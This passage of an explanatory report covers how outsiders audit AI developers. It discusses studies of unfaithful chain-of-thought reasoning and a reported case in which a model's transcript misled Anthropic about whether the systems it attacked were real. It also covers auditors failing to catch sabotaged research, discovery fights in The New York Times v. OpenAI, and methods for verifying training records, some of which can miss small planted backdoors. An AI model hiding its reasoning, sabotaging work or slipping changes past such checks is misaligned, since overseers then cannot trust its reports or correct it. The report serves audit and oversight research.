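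Before these incidents, researchers had measured how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent, so a reader of the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

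The UK institute's 2026 figures concern a related omission. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. These figures do not show how often the models considered harm without writing it down, because in the other runs they may not have considered it at all.

METR responded to the 2025 findings in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), arguing that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down but has to work through a complicated one in writing. When METR tested complicated hints, the models' reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints. Dangerous plans tend to be complicated, so written reasoning could still expose them. Anthropic takes a similar view and calls written reasoning "a useful but imperfect tool".

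The Mythos 5 transcript fits both sides of this argument. The model's plan needed many steps over many hours, and the model wrote them out. But the plan did not depend on an honest judgement about whether the targets were real, and the transcript misled Anthropic on that point. An auditor can therefore rely on written reasoning more for what a model was trying to do than for why it thought this was acceptable.

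An auditor needs more than the transcript to check the second point. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can repeat the reading, but only someone with access to the model can ask it follow-up questions or rerun it with altered evidence. Studying the model's internal activity requires access to its weights or help from Anthropic. In July, Anthropic said its planned review with METR would include access to the relevant models and all the transcripts. The agreement announced in September also lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend.

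Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors could tell sabotaged research from honest work little better than chance, even with a full record and the freedom to experiment.

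## Inspecting training data and chat logs under court order: The New York Times v. OpenAI

METR sees only what a developer agrees to show it, but in a lawsuit, a judge can order a company to open its records to people trying to prove that it broke the law. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles. A federal court in Manhattan is handling the case together with similar suits from other publishers. Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on most disputes over evidence.

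The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs, wanted to know which of their articles were in OpenAI's training data and how often ChatGPT repeats those articles to users. An auditor might ask the same questions, but the publishers want damages and OpenAI wants to avoid paying them, so neither is a neutral source. Most of the public evidence comes from their court filings, where the key passages are often blacked out.

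### Searching on OpenAI's machines

In February 2024, the Times asked for documents showing how OpenAI had used its articles. OpenAI offered to let the publishers search the training data themselves. At a hearing that September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the data efficiently, according to the News Plaintiffs' (2026) later motion for sanctions.

The inspection began in October in a single room in San Francisco, where the publishers' lawyers and experts had to use laptops that OpenAI provided. In a joint letter to Wang in November 2024, the publishers and OpenAI each described how the inspection was going. OpenAI had put several hundred terabytes of text into file storage, built a virtual machine (a simulated computer) to search it, and installed software that the publishers requested. By 1 November, the publishers had spent 27 person-days in the room and found millions of their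 works.

The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and wrote that OpenAI had shut down searches while they were running. OpenAI said the publishers' experts had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches, and that the disruptions stopped once the experts managed the machine's resources better. The system logs that could settle the dispute were presumably on OpenAI's machines too.

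On 14 November, OpenAI engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results from one of two dedicated virtual machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or the file names. In a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, the publishers wrote that without those, they could not use the recovered files to determine where OpenAI had used their articles to build its models. They had to redo a week's work, but had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional.

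OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* gives a different cause. It says that the Times asked for a change to the machine's set-up, and that this wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive where the Times should not have been storing its searches. OpenAI says that no actual data was lost and the Times only had to rerun the searches.

Both sides agree that the folder structure disappeared, and neither says that the training data was damaged. Losing the folder structure was still a loss of data, because a list of matching articles is much less useful if nobody knows which dataset each match came from. But the publishers could recreate their results, so they lost time and money more than evidence.

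An auditor can avoid this problem by keeping its working papers somewhere the auditee cannot erase them. OpenAI had a reason to stop people from taking training data out of the room, but a list of file names and match positions would contain almost none of that data.

The publishers then spent another three months negotiating over searches OpenAI would run for them. OpenAI handed over the results nine months after telling the court it couldn't search efficiently. This was an easy search by the standards of AI auditing, because the publishers had the full text of every article they were looking for. An auditor looking for training examples that taught a model to hide its reasoning has no such text to match. Even a perfect match shows only that an article was in a dataset, and proving that a particular model trained on it takes other methods.

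### What OpenAI deleted

OpenAI stores ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. It deletes conversations that users have removed or marked as temporary. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that OpenAI normally kept temporary chats and the outputs of its API, which lets other companies' software use its models, for no more than 30 days.

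These rules are ordinary, and many users would want them, but an American company that is sued must suspend routine deletion of relevant records. The Times reminded OpenAI of this in January 2024. The publishers say OpenAI nevertheless destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer conversations, and compressed tens of billions more. The compressed logs still exist, but the publishers count them as lost because nobody can search them without unpacking them. OpenAI told the court it was "unequivocally false" that it had targeted deletions in response to the litigation.

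In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to order OpenAI to preserve the logs. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data*, 2025). Judge Wang at first refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still had not said whether it would. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

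OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the small number it had destroyed could not add much. She declined three days later in another *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025). Stein upheld her order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete their chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

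Nobody has shown that this inference is correct, but OpenAI's argument works only if it is wrong. Suppose users delete 5 per cent of conversations, and those are ten times as likely as the rest to reproduce an article. A study of the remaining 95 per cent would underestimate the true rate of reproduction by about 31 per cent, however large its sample.

By October 2025 the court had replaced the blanket order with targeted, time-limited preservation, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) described. OpenAI says it has restored users' control over their chats. The publishers claim that OpenAI never fully obeyed the blanket order while it was in force, and in February 2026 Wang said that "how and whether" OpenAI had complied was still an issue.

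OpenAI accused the Times of destroying evidence that the newspaper's employees used AI tools. The Times replied that it had inadvertently deleted a limited set of logs and kept the "vast majority", according to MLex's *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025).

### The sample of 20 million conversations

Nobody could read tens of billions of conversations, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the technical work needed to prepare more, and the publishers accepted this as a first step.

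The larger sample would have reduced random error by a factor of about 2.4 and given the publishers more individual examples to show a jury. It would still have lacked the conversations that had already been deleted.

In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' works. In November, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), she concluded that a complete analysis needed the seemingly irrelevant logs too. Without them, an auditor could not check what OpenAI's search had missed. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, as MLex reported in *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

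By then OpenAI had delivered a version that Wang called "unusable". It had agreed to de-identify the conversations, which means removing names and other details that could reveal who wrote them. An AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang put at over a thousand per log. OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hid some of their own names and web domains, which are obvious search terms.

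Some of the 20 million conversations were also not the ones the publishers had selected. In their sanctions motion, the publishers say OpenAI replaced about 10 per cent of the sample, including more than a million conversations (about 5 per cent) because it had deleted the originals and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". Their expert concluded that the sample underrepresents conversations in which ChatGPT fetched live web pages, where it could have drawn directly on the publishers' sites. The figures behind this conclusion are blacked out in the public version of the motion.

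Random replacements would keep the sample at its full size but would not make it representative again, for the same reason as in the 5 per cent example above. OpenAI could have limited the damage by copying the selected conversations to separate storage on the day of selection.

The publishers later learned that OpenAI had held two other collections all along, of 78 million and 10 million conversations. OpenAI had built them for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to stop its models from repeating copyrighted text. According to the publishers, it had already de-identified them. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predated its filter against such repetition, Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These collections can't replace the sample because they contain no conversations in which ChatGPT fetched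 web pages.

In May, OpenAI said that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The publishers therefore had access to the dataset for a year without recognising it, while OpenAI opposed producing it. The publishers suspect that OpenAI overlooked the files or hid them. An auditor in the same position needs a signed index of every dataset on the machine, stating where each one came from and what the company used it for. OpenAI had also told the publishers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

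### What a court can do that a contracted auditor can't

The Giraffe collections became known largely because OpenAI had to provide a witness under oath. Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, had signed five declarations for the court, and in one from May 2025 he wrote that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. Wang found that he was badly prepared for his first deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and that OpenAI's objections had obstructed it, so she ordered a second. In April 2026, according to the publishers, he acknowledged that OpenAI could search its logs and had compiled the two collections.

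The publishers say this proves that OpenAI misled the court for two years. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), and said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process. The deposition could show who is right, but most of it is redacted in public documents (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

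Some of OpenAI's statements could be accurate if read narrowly. A tool that searches 78 million prepared conversations may not work on tens of billions of compressed ones. But a judge deciding whether to order the logs preserved or sampled would surely have wanted to know about the tool.

| Power | How the court used it | What a contracted auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop deletion | Ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs | Rely on retention terms in the contract |
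| Compel access | Ordered production of 20 million logs, then 88 million | Ask, and report a refusal if the contract allows it |
| Question staff | Took sworn declarations and ordered a second deposition | Hold interviews, normally not under oath |
| Punish | Can award costs, exclude evidence or treat facts as proven | Criticise the company, withhold an opinion or resign |
| Appoint a neutral expert | Can do so, but the filings describe searches by the parties' own staff and experts | Should be the neutral expert |
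| Decide what the public sees | The judge rules on sealing | The contract usually gives the auditee some control |

The last of these powers has already had an effect. *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the public could read OpenAI and Microsoft messages that had been under seal. In one of them, the head of ChatGPT called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers. OpenAI is unlikely to have released that message voluntarily during the case.

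The court can in principle impose strong penalties, but the process is slow. In July 2026 the publishers asked it to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to treat it as proven that ChatGPT's logs show substantial copying. They also want OpenAI to pay their costs. For lost electronic records, the harshest penalties require proof that the company intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A contracted auditor doesn't need to prove intent and can decline to give an opinion on any period for which logs are missing.

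Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March, and the July motion appears to be undecided. OpenAI's page about the lawsuit lists its victories up to October 2026 but no denial of the motion, which it would probably include if there had been one. The main question in the case is fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission. As of 2 November, the publishers, who now assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling on it, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reports that the administration supports OpenAI on that question.

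The publishers made their first request in February 2024 and got the testimony they consider decisive 26 months later. By comparison, METR questioned Anthropic's statement about chain-of-thought training in 2025 and got a corrected answer within about two months. Anthropic wanted METR's review to succeed, whereas each answer from OpenAI could increase the damages it might owe. A court is therefore more useful as a last resort if a contracted audit fails than as a replacement for one. An audit contract could borrow some of the court's methods, for example by requiring a named engineer to sign each factual answer and correct it promptly if it proves wrong.

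### Complete logs and private conversations

Users had the most to lose from complete logs, but they were not parties to the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified them, and doubted that anonymisation would protect them. That doubt is reasonable, because someone who describes an illness, a job and a divorce may be recognisable without a name. Removing more detail protects users better but also removes evidence, as the 19 billion redactions did.

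The publishers called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext. The concern can be sincere and still serve OpenAI's interests, because deleting logs protects users from exposure and the company from scrutiny. The courts mostly dealt with the conflict by limiting who could see the data. A protective order covers the 20 million conversations, and OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material.

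A developer could reduce the conflict by searching its logs before it deletes them. Early in the case, the publishers asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles and keep the matches. OpenAI said it lacked the technology. This method would have spared nearly all users from having their logs kept. However, it only helps with questions that someone thinks to ask before the logs are deleted, and the auditee runs the search.

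Keeping a small random sample of conversations would help auditors answer questions that arise later. An outside custodian could set aside one conversation in 100,000 before anyone can delete it and hold it encrypted for a fixed period. Users would have to know that "temporary" chats might be kept this way, and some privacy laws might not allow it. The developer could also publish monthly counts of deleted conversations by product and reason. From these counts, which contain nothing personal, an auditor could learn how much is missing, but not what the deleted conversations said.

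Privacy is a much weaker reason to delete records of a developer's own tests than to delete customers' chats. The transcripts in which Claude models broke into real companies came from exercises. They may contain outsiders' data that a model took, which Anthropic should protect, but no user had asked Anthropic to delete the transcripts.

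## Checking a training record by recomputing it

The publishers could search OpenAI's datasets for their articles, but a match did not show which model had trained on the text. Even an accurate and complete list of datasets may belong to a different model. An auditor can test whether the developer's records match a model by repeating part of the training from those records and comparing the result with the weights the developer saved at the time.

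Researchers have worked on checking training records by recomputing them since 2021. Their largest tests have used models with about two billion weights, and the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell are almost certainly far bigger.

### Steps and checkpoints

Training usually begins with random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of examples and measures how badly it predicts them, which is called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

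new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

An auditor can repeat training step 5,000 without repeating the 4,999 before it if they have the weights from just before that step, the batch of data it used, and the settings. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how much the step changes the weights.

Developers already save the weights at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between one checkpoint and the next is a segment. Many training methods also carry forward running averages of past gradients, which a checkpoint then has to include. The checkpoints, the code, the settings, and the data in the order it was used make up a training transcript, which is complete enough for someone else to repeat the training step by step.

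### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which started this line of research, proposed a scheme for settling disputes over stolen models, not for safety audits. The scheme rests on the theory that only the party that trained a model would have a valid record of its training. It was also intended for companies that outsource training to computers they don't control.

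During training, the developer saves a checkpoint of the weights every *k* steps, records which examples went into each batch, and keeps a fingerprint of the data. A verifier later checks that the starting weights look random or came from an earlier model with its own proof. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

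Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, write the test for a single step as

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here θᵢ stands for the recorded weights before the step, xᵢ for the batch and g for the training step. The verifier computes g(θᵢ, xᵢ) and compares the result with θᵢ₊₁, the weights the developer recorded after the step. The distance d between the two must not exceed the tolerance ε.

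To save work, Jia and colleagues had the verifier recompute only the training segments that changed the model most in each pass through the data, where they expected a forger's errors to be clearest. Other researchers later found ways to pass the check without honest training. A fixed rule for choosing segments also lets a dishonest developer predict which parts of the record nobody will check. It is safer for the auditor to choose segments at random after the developer has handed over the record.

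A developer under audit is also a stronger opponent than the thief in the 2021 scheme. The thief may have the finished model, the data and the settings, but not the record of the run, and gains from forging one only if that costs less than training. The developer has the true record to work from, and might spend more than the original training cost to hide a forbidden dataset. Shavit (2023) made this point in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* about governments checking on each other, where the stakes could justify almost any expense.

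### Why the test needs a tolerance, and what gets through it

Two honest people who repeat the same training step on different chips will usually get slightly different weights. Computers round numbers to a fixed length, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

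Training chips split each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split it differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained a model on three types of Nvidia chip and got different weights, even with the same software and random seed and every available setting for repeatable results.

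These differences are tiny in one step but grow over a run. Jia and colleagues measured them on a small image classifier, as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001. Repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and batches gave about 0.95, so the copy ended up nearly as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. An auditor therefore has to recompute the run in segments, starting each one from the developer's checkpoint, to keep the errors from building up.

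The tolerance for hardware noise has to be wide enough for an honest developer to pass, so it also lets through any dishonest change that moves the weights by less than that noise. Adding a few documents to the training data may be a small enough change to pass. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPEN-1B* that checks of this kind could miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, because a handful of training examples can be enough to create one.

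Jia and colleagues say that the verifier must calibrate the tolerance to the hardware, the model, the data and the spacing of checkpoints. The developer will often know much more than the auditor about how noisy its own machines are, and has a reason to overstate the noise. An auditor should measure the noise independently by repeating the same segment several times.

### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted the scheme to check whether the developer has named the data it really used, which is a question an auditor is more likely to ask. They assume the auditor can see the data, code and weights and will keep them secret. Their protocol works as follows.

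1. Before training, the developer computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every example and combines these hashes with a random number of its own into a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. The developer trains the model, saves checkpoints and gives the auditor the transcript.
3. The auditor confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question, rebuilds the seed from the data, and checks that it produces the recorded starting weights and data order.
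4. For every segment, the auditor tests whether the checkpoint shows signs of having just learned the data that the developer listed for it.
5. The auditor repeats the segments that look odd, plus some chosen at random, and compares the weights within a tolerance.

The seed prevents the developer from working backwards. Changing one character in one example changes the seed, which gives different starting weights and a completely different order of examples. To claim afterwards that it had used another dataset, a developer would need checkpoints that fitted the new order too. The seed also closes a gap in the 2021 scheme, whose statistical test for random-looking starting weights was loose enough for a forger to exploit.

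#### How the memorisation checks work

The fourth step relies on an effect that Choi and colleagues believed nobody had documented before. Just after a model trains on a text, it predicts that text better than comparable texts it has never seen, and the advantage then gradually fades. They measure it as

memorisation = average loss on held-out examples − loss on this example

and look at how much this number rises from one checkpoint to the next. If the record is true, examples from a given segment should show their biggest rise at the checkpoint that ends it.

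To test the order of the data, the auditor draws some examples from the claimed segment and counts how many rose by more than the median for all the training data. If the order is false, about half should do so. If 70 out of 100 do, the order is probably right, since chance would produce a result that high only about once in 25,000 tries.

A similar count gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. The auditor sets a threshold so that a tenth of the held-out examples show a smaller rise. Skipped examples should behave like held-out ones, so about a tenth of them should also fall below the threshold. If 4 per cent of the segment's examples do, the developer skipped at most about 40 per cent of the segment (0.04 divided by 0.10). The true figure could be zero, so this result justifies repeating the segment but doesn't prove cheating.

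#### The experiments and the 1.3 per cent

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested the memorisation effect on three models from the open Pythia family, because Pythia's makers had published the exact order of the training data. The largest of the three had a billion weights. The effect was clearer in the larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

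They then made false records. The memorisation pattern broke off or disappeared when they joined the records of two different runs or included checkpoints that no training had produced. When they left part of the listed data out of training, even 5 per cent, the count described above separated the false segments from honest ones.

Extra data was harder to detect. In one test, the researchers secretly added data to a single segment, either 50 per cent more from the same source or 5 per cent computer code. The memorisation checks found nothing wrong, because an auditor can't test for texts it doesn't know about. But the weights had moved unusually far in that segment, and repeating the training for that segment exposed the mismatch.

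The checks on memorisation and data order take about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. For each segment, the auditor calculates the loss on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the segment's examples. Calculating the loss on an example takes about a third as much computing as training on it (4 × 1% × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%).

That figure leaves out the fifth step. The GPT-2 run had only 18 segments, so repeating one would take another 5.6 per cent of the original computing, and repeating three would take about 17 per cent. The whole protocol can therefore require many times the headline figure, depending on how many segments the auditor repeats and how long they are.

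### How many segments to repeat

If a share *p* of the segments is false, *n* random checks include at least one false segment with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with random samples of transcripts. When 1 per cent of segments are false, 50 checks include one about 39 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 300 checks to raise that to 95 per cent.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 50 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
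|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 29 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | About 3,000 |

These figures assume that the run has very many segments and that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. If the tolerance hides half of the false segments, the auditor in the third row needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

The computing and storage needed for a check depend on how many checkpoints divide the run. Repeating 300 segments out of 10,000 takes 3 per cent of the original computing. But Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes. Saving only 1,000 would reduce the storage to one petabyte, but repeating 300 segments would then take 30 per cent of the original computing.

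Choi and colleagues suggest a way around this, though nobody seems to have tried it at scale. The auditor picks a long segment of the training run, and the developer repeats it on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and they repeat the process until the segment is short enough for the auditor to recompute independently. The developer does most of the computation, so the auditor needs much less hardware.

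An auditor who picks segments at random would have to recompute 9,500 of 10,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including a single false one. This is the best argument for statistical checks, which take less computation, cover every segment and can flag the suspicious ones for the auditor.

### Snapshots taken on the chips

In the checks described so far, the developer chooses which training run to present, so it could give the auditor a flawless training transcript for one model and never mention a second. Shavit's proposal is meant to catch this by having the chips store evidence of what they trained.

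A chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory. It would save the copy to the developer's own storage and keep only a hash of it, either on the chip or on a server the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

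Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to provide the matching weights and a transcript of the training run that produced them. If it could not, or if the transcript failed the kind of checks described above, the inspectors would have found a problem.

The sample of chips can be small if the hidden run is large. Suppose a company secretly uses a tenth of its chips for a month, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. About 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one snapshot, so a randomly chosen chip has a 9.5 per cent chance of holding evidence. Inspecting 24 chips gives a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence, whether the company owns a thousand chips or a hundred thousand.

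Smaller runs take much more work to find. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year it would take to catch runs of various sizes with 90 per cent probability:

| Size of the hidden run | Company with 1,000 chips | Company with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 243 | About 24,300 |
| PaLM (2022) | 29 | About 2,980 |
| A run about four times the size of PaLM | 7 | 771 |

The system is only a design, and Shavit describes several gaps. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. Firmware can't reliably distinguish training a model from forecasting the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. Inspectors would also need a full list of who owns which chips, as part of accounting for all computing use. The design also needs a test for transcripts that even a government couldn't cheat, and no such test existed in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements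 About AI Development* (2025) rated the feasibility of on-chip logging as medium and put it one to five years away.

Shavit's plan addresses one of the publishers' complaints about their inspection room, where they depended on OpenAI's laptops and virtual machines. The developer would first hand over only hashes of its transcript. The actual data and weights would go to a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster would check them against the hashes, repeat parts of the training and report whether they matched, so the inspector would never see the data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this arrangement among the tools for verifying a treaty.

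### What these checks can miss

Choi and colleagues say their method would not detect someone who added a modest amount of data in a small number of segments, which is its most important gap. They also say it can't yet find copyright violations or backdoors. The method could support a claim like "we trained mostly on these sources", but not "we never trained on that newspaper", and many of the claims people want audited are that particular data was never used.

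A transcript can also omit training that happened before its first checkpoint, even if it is accurate from then on. The seed rules this out for a model trained from scratch, but companies often start from an existing model. Jia and colleagues would require a proof for that model and any before it, back to random weights. Someone who builds on another company's published weights usually can't provide these proofs. Donaghy and colleagues note that the makers of open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek only partly disclose their data and methods.

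More than one record may also fit the same model. Kong and colleagues found that, for a given small image classifier, records listing different datasets could often pass the tolerance test. Passing the test therefore shows only that the developer could have trained the model on the listed data, not that it did. A second record is much harder to produce if the developer fixes the data order in advance and someone can prove when it was fixed.

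Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for attempts that score well, may matter even more for current models. The model produces its own training data during this stage, so the developer can't list the data in advance, and the seed no longer works. Choi and colleagues exclude this type of training from their protocol. Both of the training problems that Anthropic had to correct or explain in the cases above arose during reinforcement learning. One was the reward process that had access to the chain of thought, and the other was the exercises removed from Mythos 5's training.

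### What researchers have built since

Recent work has mostly tried to shrink the tolerance or the cost.

Srivastava and colleagues showed that small models can be checked without a tolerance. The developer trains with more digits than the finished model needs, then rounds. Rounding removes most of the hardware noise, except where a number lies almost halfway between two values and the developer's and auditor's chips round it in different directions. In those cases, the developer records the direction and the auditor rounds the same way. This method produced identical weights on three types of chip, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

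Exact matching also makes disputes easier to settle. If the two sides' final weights differ, they compare hashes at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run of 80,000 steps, about 17 comparisons identify the first step where the hashes differ, and a judge needs to recompute only that step.

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn went further in September 2026 with Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights trained on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of the data, the order in which numbers are added, and the way the chips combine their results. Anyone can repeat a single training step on an ordinary computer, with an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or only a CPU, and should get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps, and wants volunteers to check the run together by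 each repeating one step.

Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. Gensyn reports a slowdown of about five times compared with ordinary, well-optimised software, but that figure leaves out the time spent fingerprinting the weights after each step. With fingerprinting included, the training took nearly 28 days on 48 chips, whereas it would have taken about four days at the speed Gensyn measured for the ordinary software. Partly because of this slowdown, the model saw a tenth as much text as a comparable open model and does worse on benchmarks. The library that makes the results repeatable is also proprietary to Gensyn, so a sceptical auditor would have to examine it too. *OVIG* (2026) considers exact repetition difficult to deploy wherever developers have optimised their training for speed, which surely includes every frontier company.

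Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accept less certainty in exchange for much lower overhead. A program running alongside the training code takes a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, signs it and chains it to the previous entry. It also immediately repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates. They tested it on models from 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split across chips, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system performs best in set-ups like that one, where the chips spend much of their time exchanging data, so the overhead may be higher in others. The system detected undeclared data far more reliably than the statistical checks from 2023.

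This result is weaker than it sounds for two reasons. First, the tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run, which makes it easier for random checks to catch. By the arithmetic above, repeating 1 per cent of updates has a 95 per cent chance of catching a falsehood spread over 300 updates, but only a 1 per cent chance if it affects one. Second, the checking program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy, alter or imitate it, and for now they rely on disguising its code. That may be enough for an academic leaderboard, their first use for it, but a frontier company has the staff and time to reverse-engineer such a program.

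*PoLO* (2025) puts a chain of hidden marks into the model as it trains, so that checking takes only 1.5 to 10 per cent as much work as with earlier methods. Forging its record takes 1.1 to 4 times as much computing as honest training, which should deter a thief but perhaps not a developer with a serious violation to hide. *SciCheck* (2026) reruns short segments of the training and also tests whether the run as a whole looks as if it came from the declared procedure.

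#### Signed records

A simpler approach is to have someone sign the training record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says the record should cover the names and versions of the datasets, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The signature ties these claims to the exact bytes of the finished model, so nobody can attach them to another model.

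A signature shows who made a claim and that it hasn't changed since, but a claim signed by the developer may still be false. In *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026), the training platform therefore writes and signs the record. Developers submit data and settings but can't run their own code, and the platform records what it did. The system added almost no running time and reliably detected later changes to the files.

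This means trusting whoever runs the platform instead of the developer. A neutral operator could make that worthwhile, and Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a consumer protection agency as a possible backer. But the prototype handles only a few standard types of small model. Frontier developers also run their own data centres and write their own training code, so they would be signing their own training records.

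#### Proofs that need no repetition

In principle, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a training calculation was correct, without the auditor having to repeat it or see the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step and combine the results into one certificate for the whole run. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start because some methods change only a small add-on and leave the large model fixed.

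Producing these proofs is still slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes for one batch of 16 images. Liu and Sharma cite a newer, much faster one that needs just under a second per update for a model of 10 million weights. But Open-1B is 160 times larger than that model, and its training took about 81,000 updates.

| Work | Largest model tested | What it costs | What the auditor still takes on trust |
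|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Image classifier, about 23 million weights | Storage for checkpoints, plus the repeated segments | That changes smaller than the tolerance don't matter |
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million weights (1 billion for the memorisation effect) | 1.3% of training, plus the repeated segments | That nobody added a little data in a few places |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Higher-precision training and a log of rounding choices | That someone with enough computing repeats the run |
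| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | About 5 times slower, or 7 with fingerprinting | That volunteers check enough steps, and that the library works as described |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 1.19 times the time and 1.11 times the memory | That the developer can't tamper with the checking program |
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | Small classification and regression models | Almost nothing | The operator of the platform |

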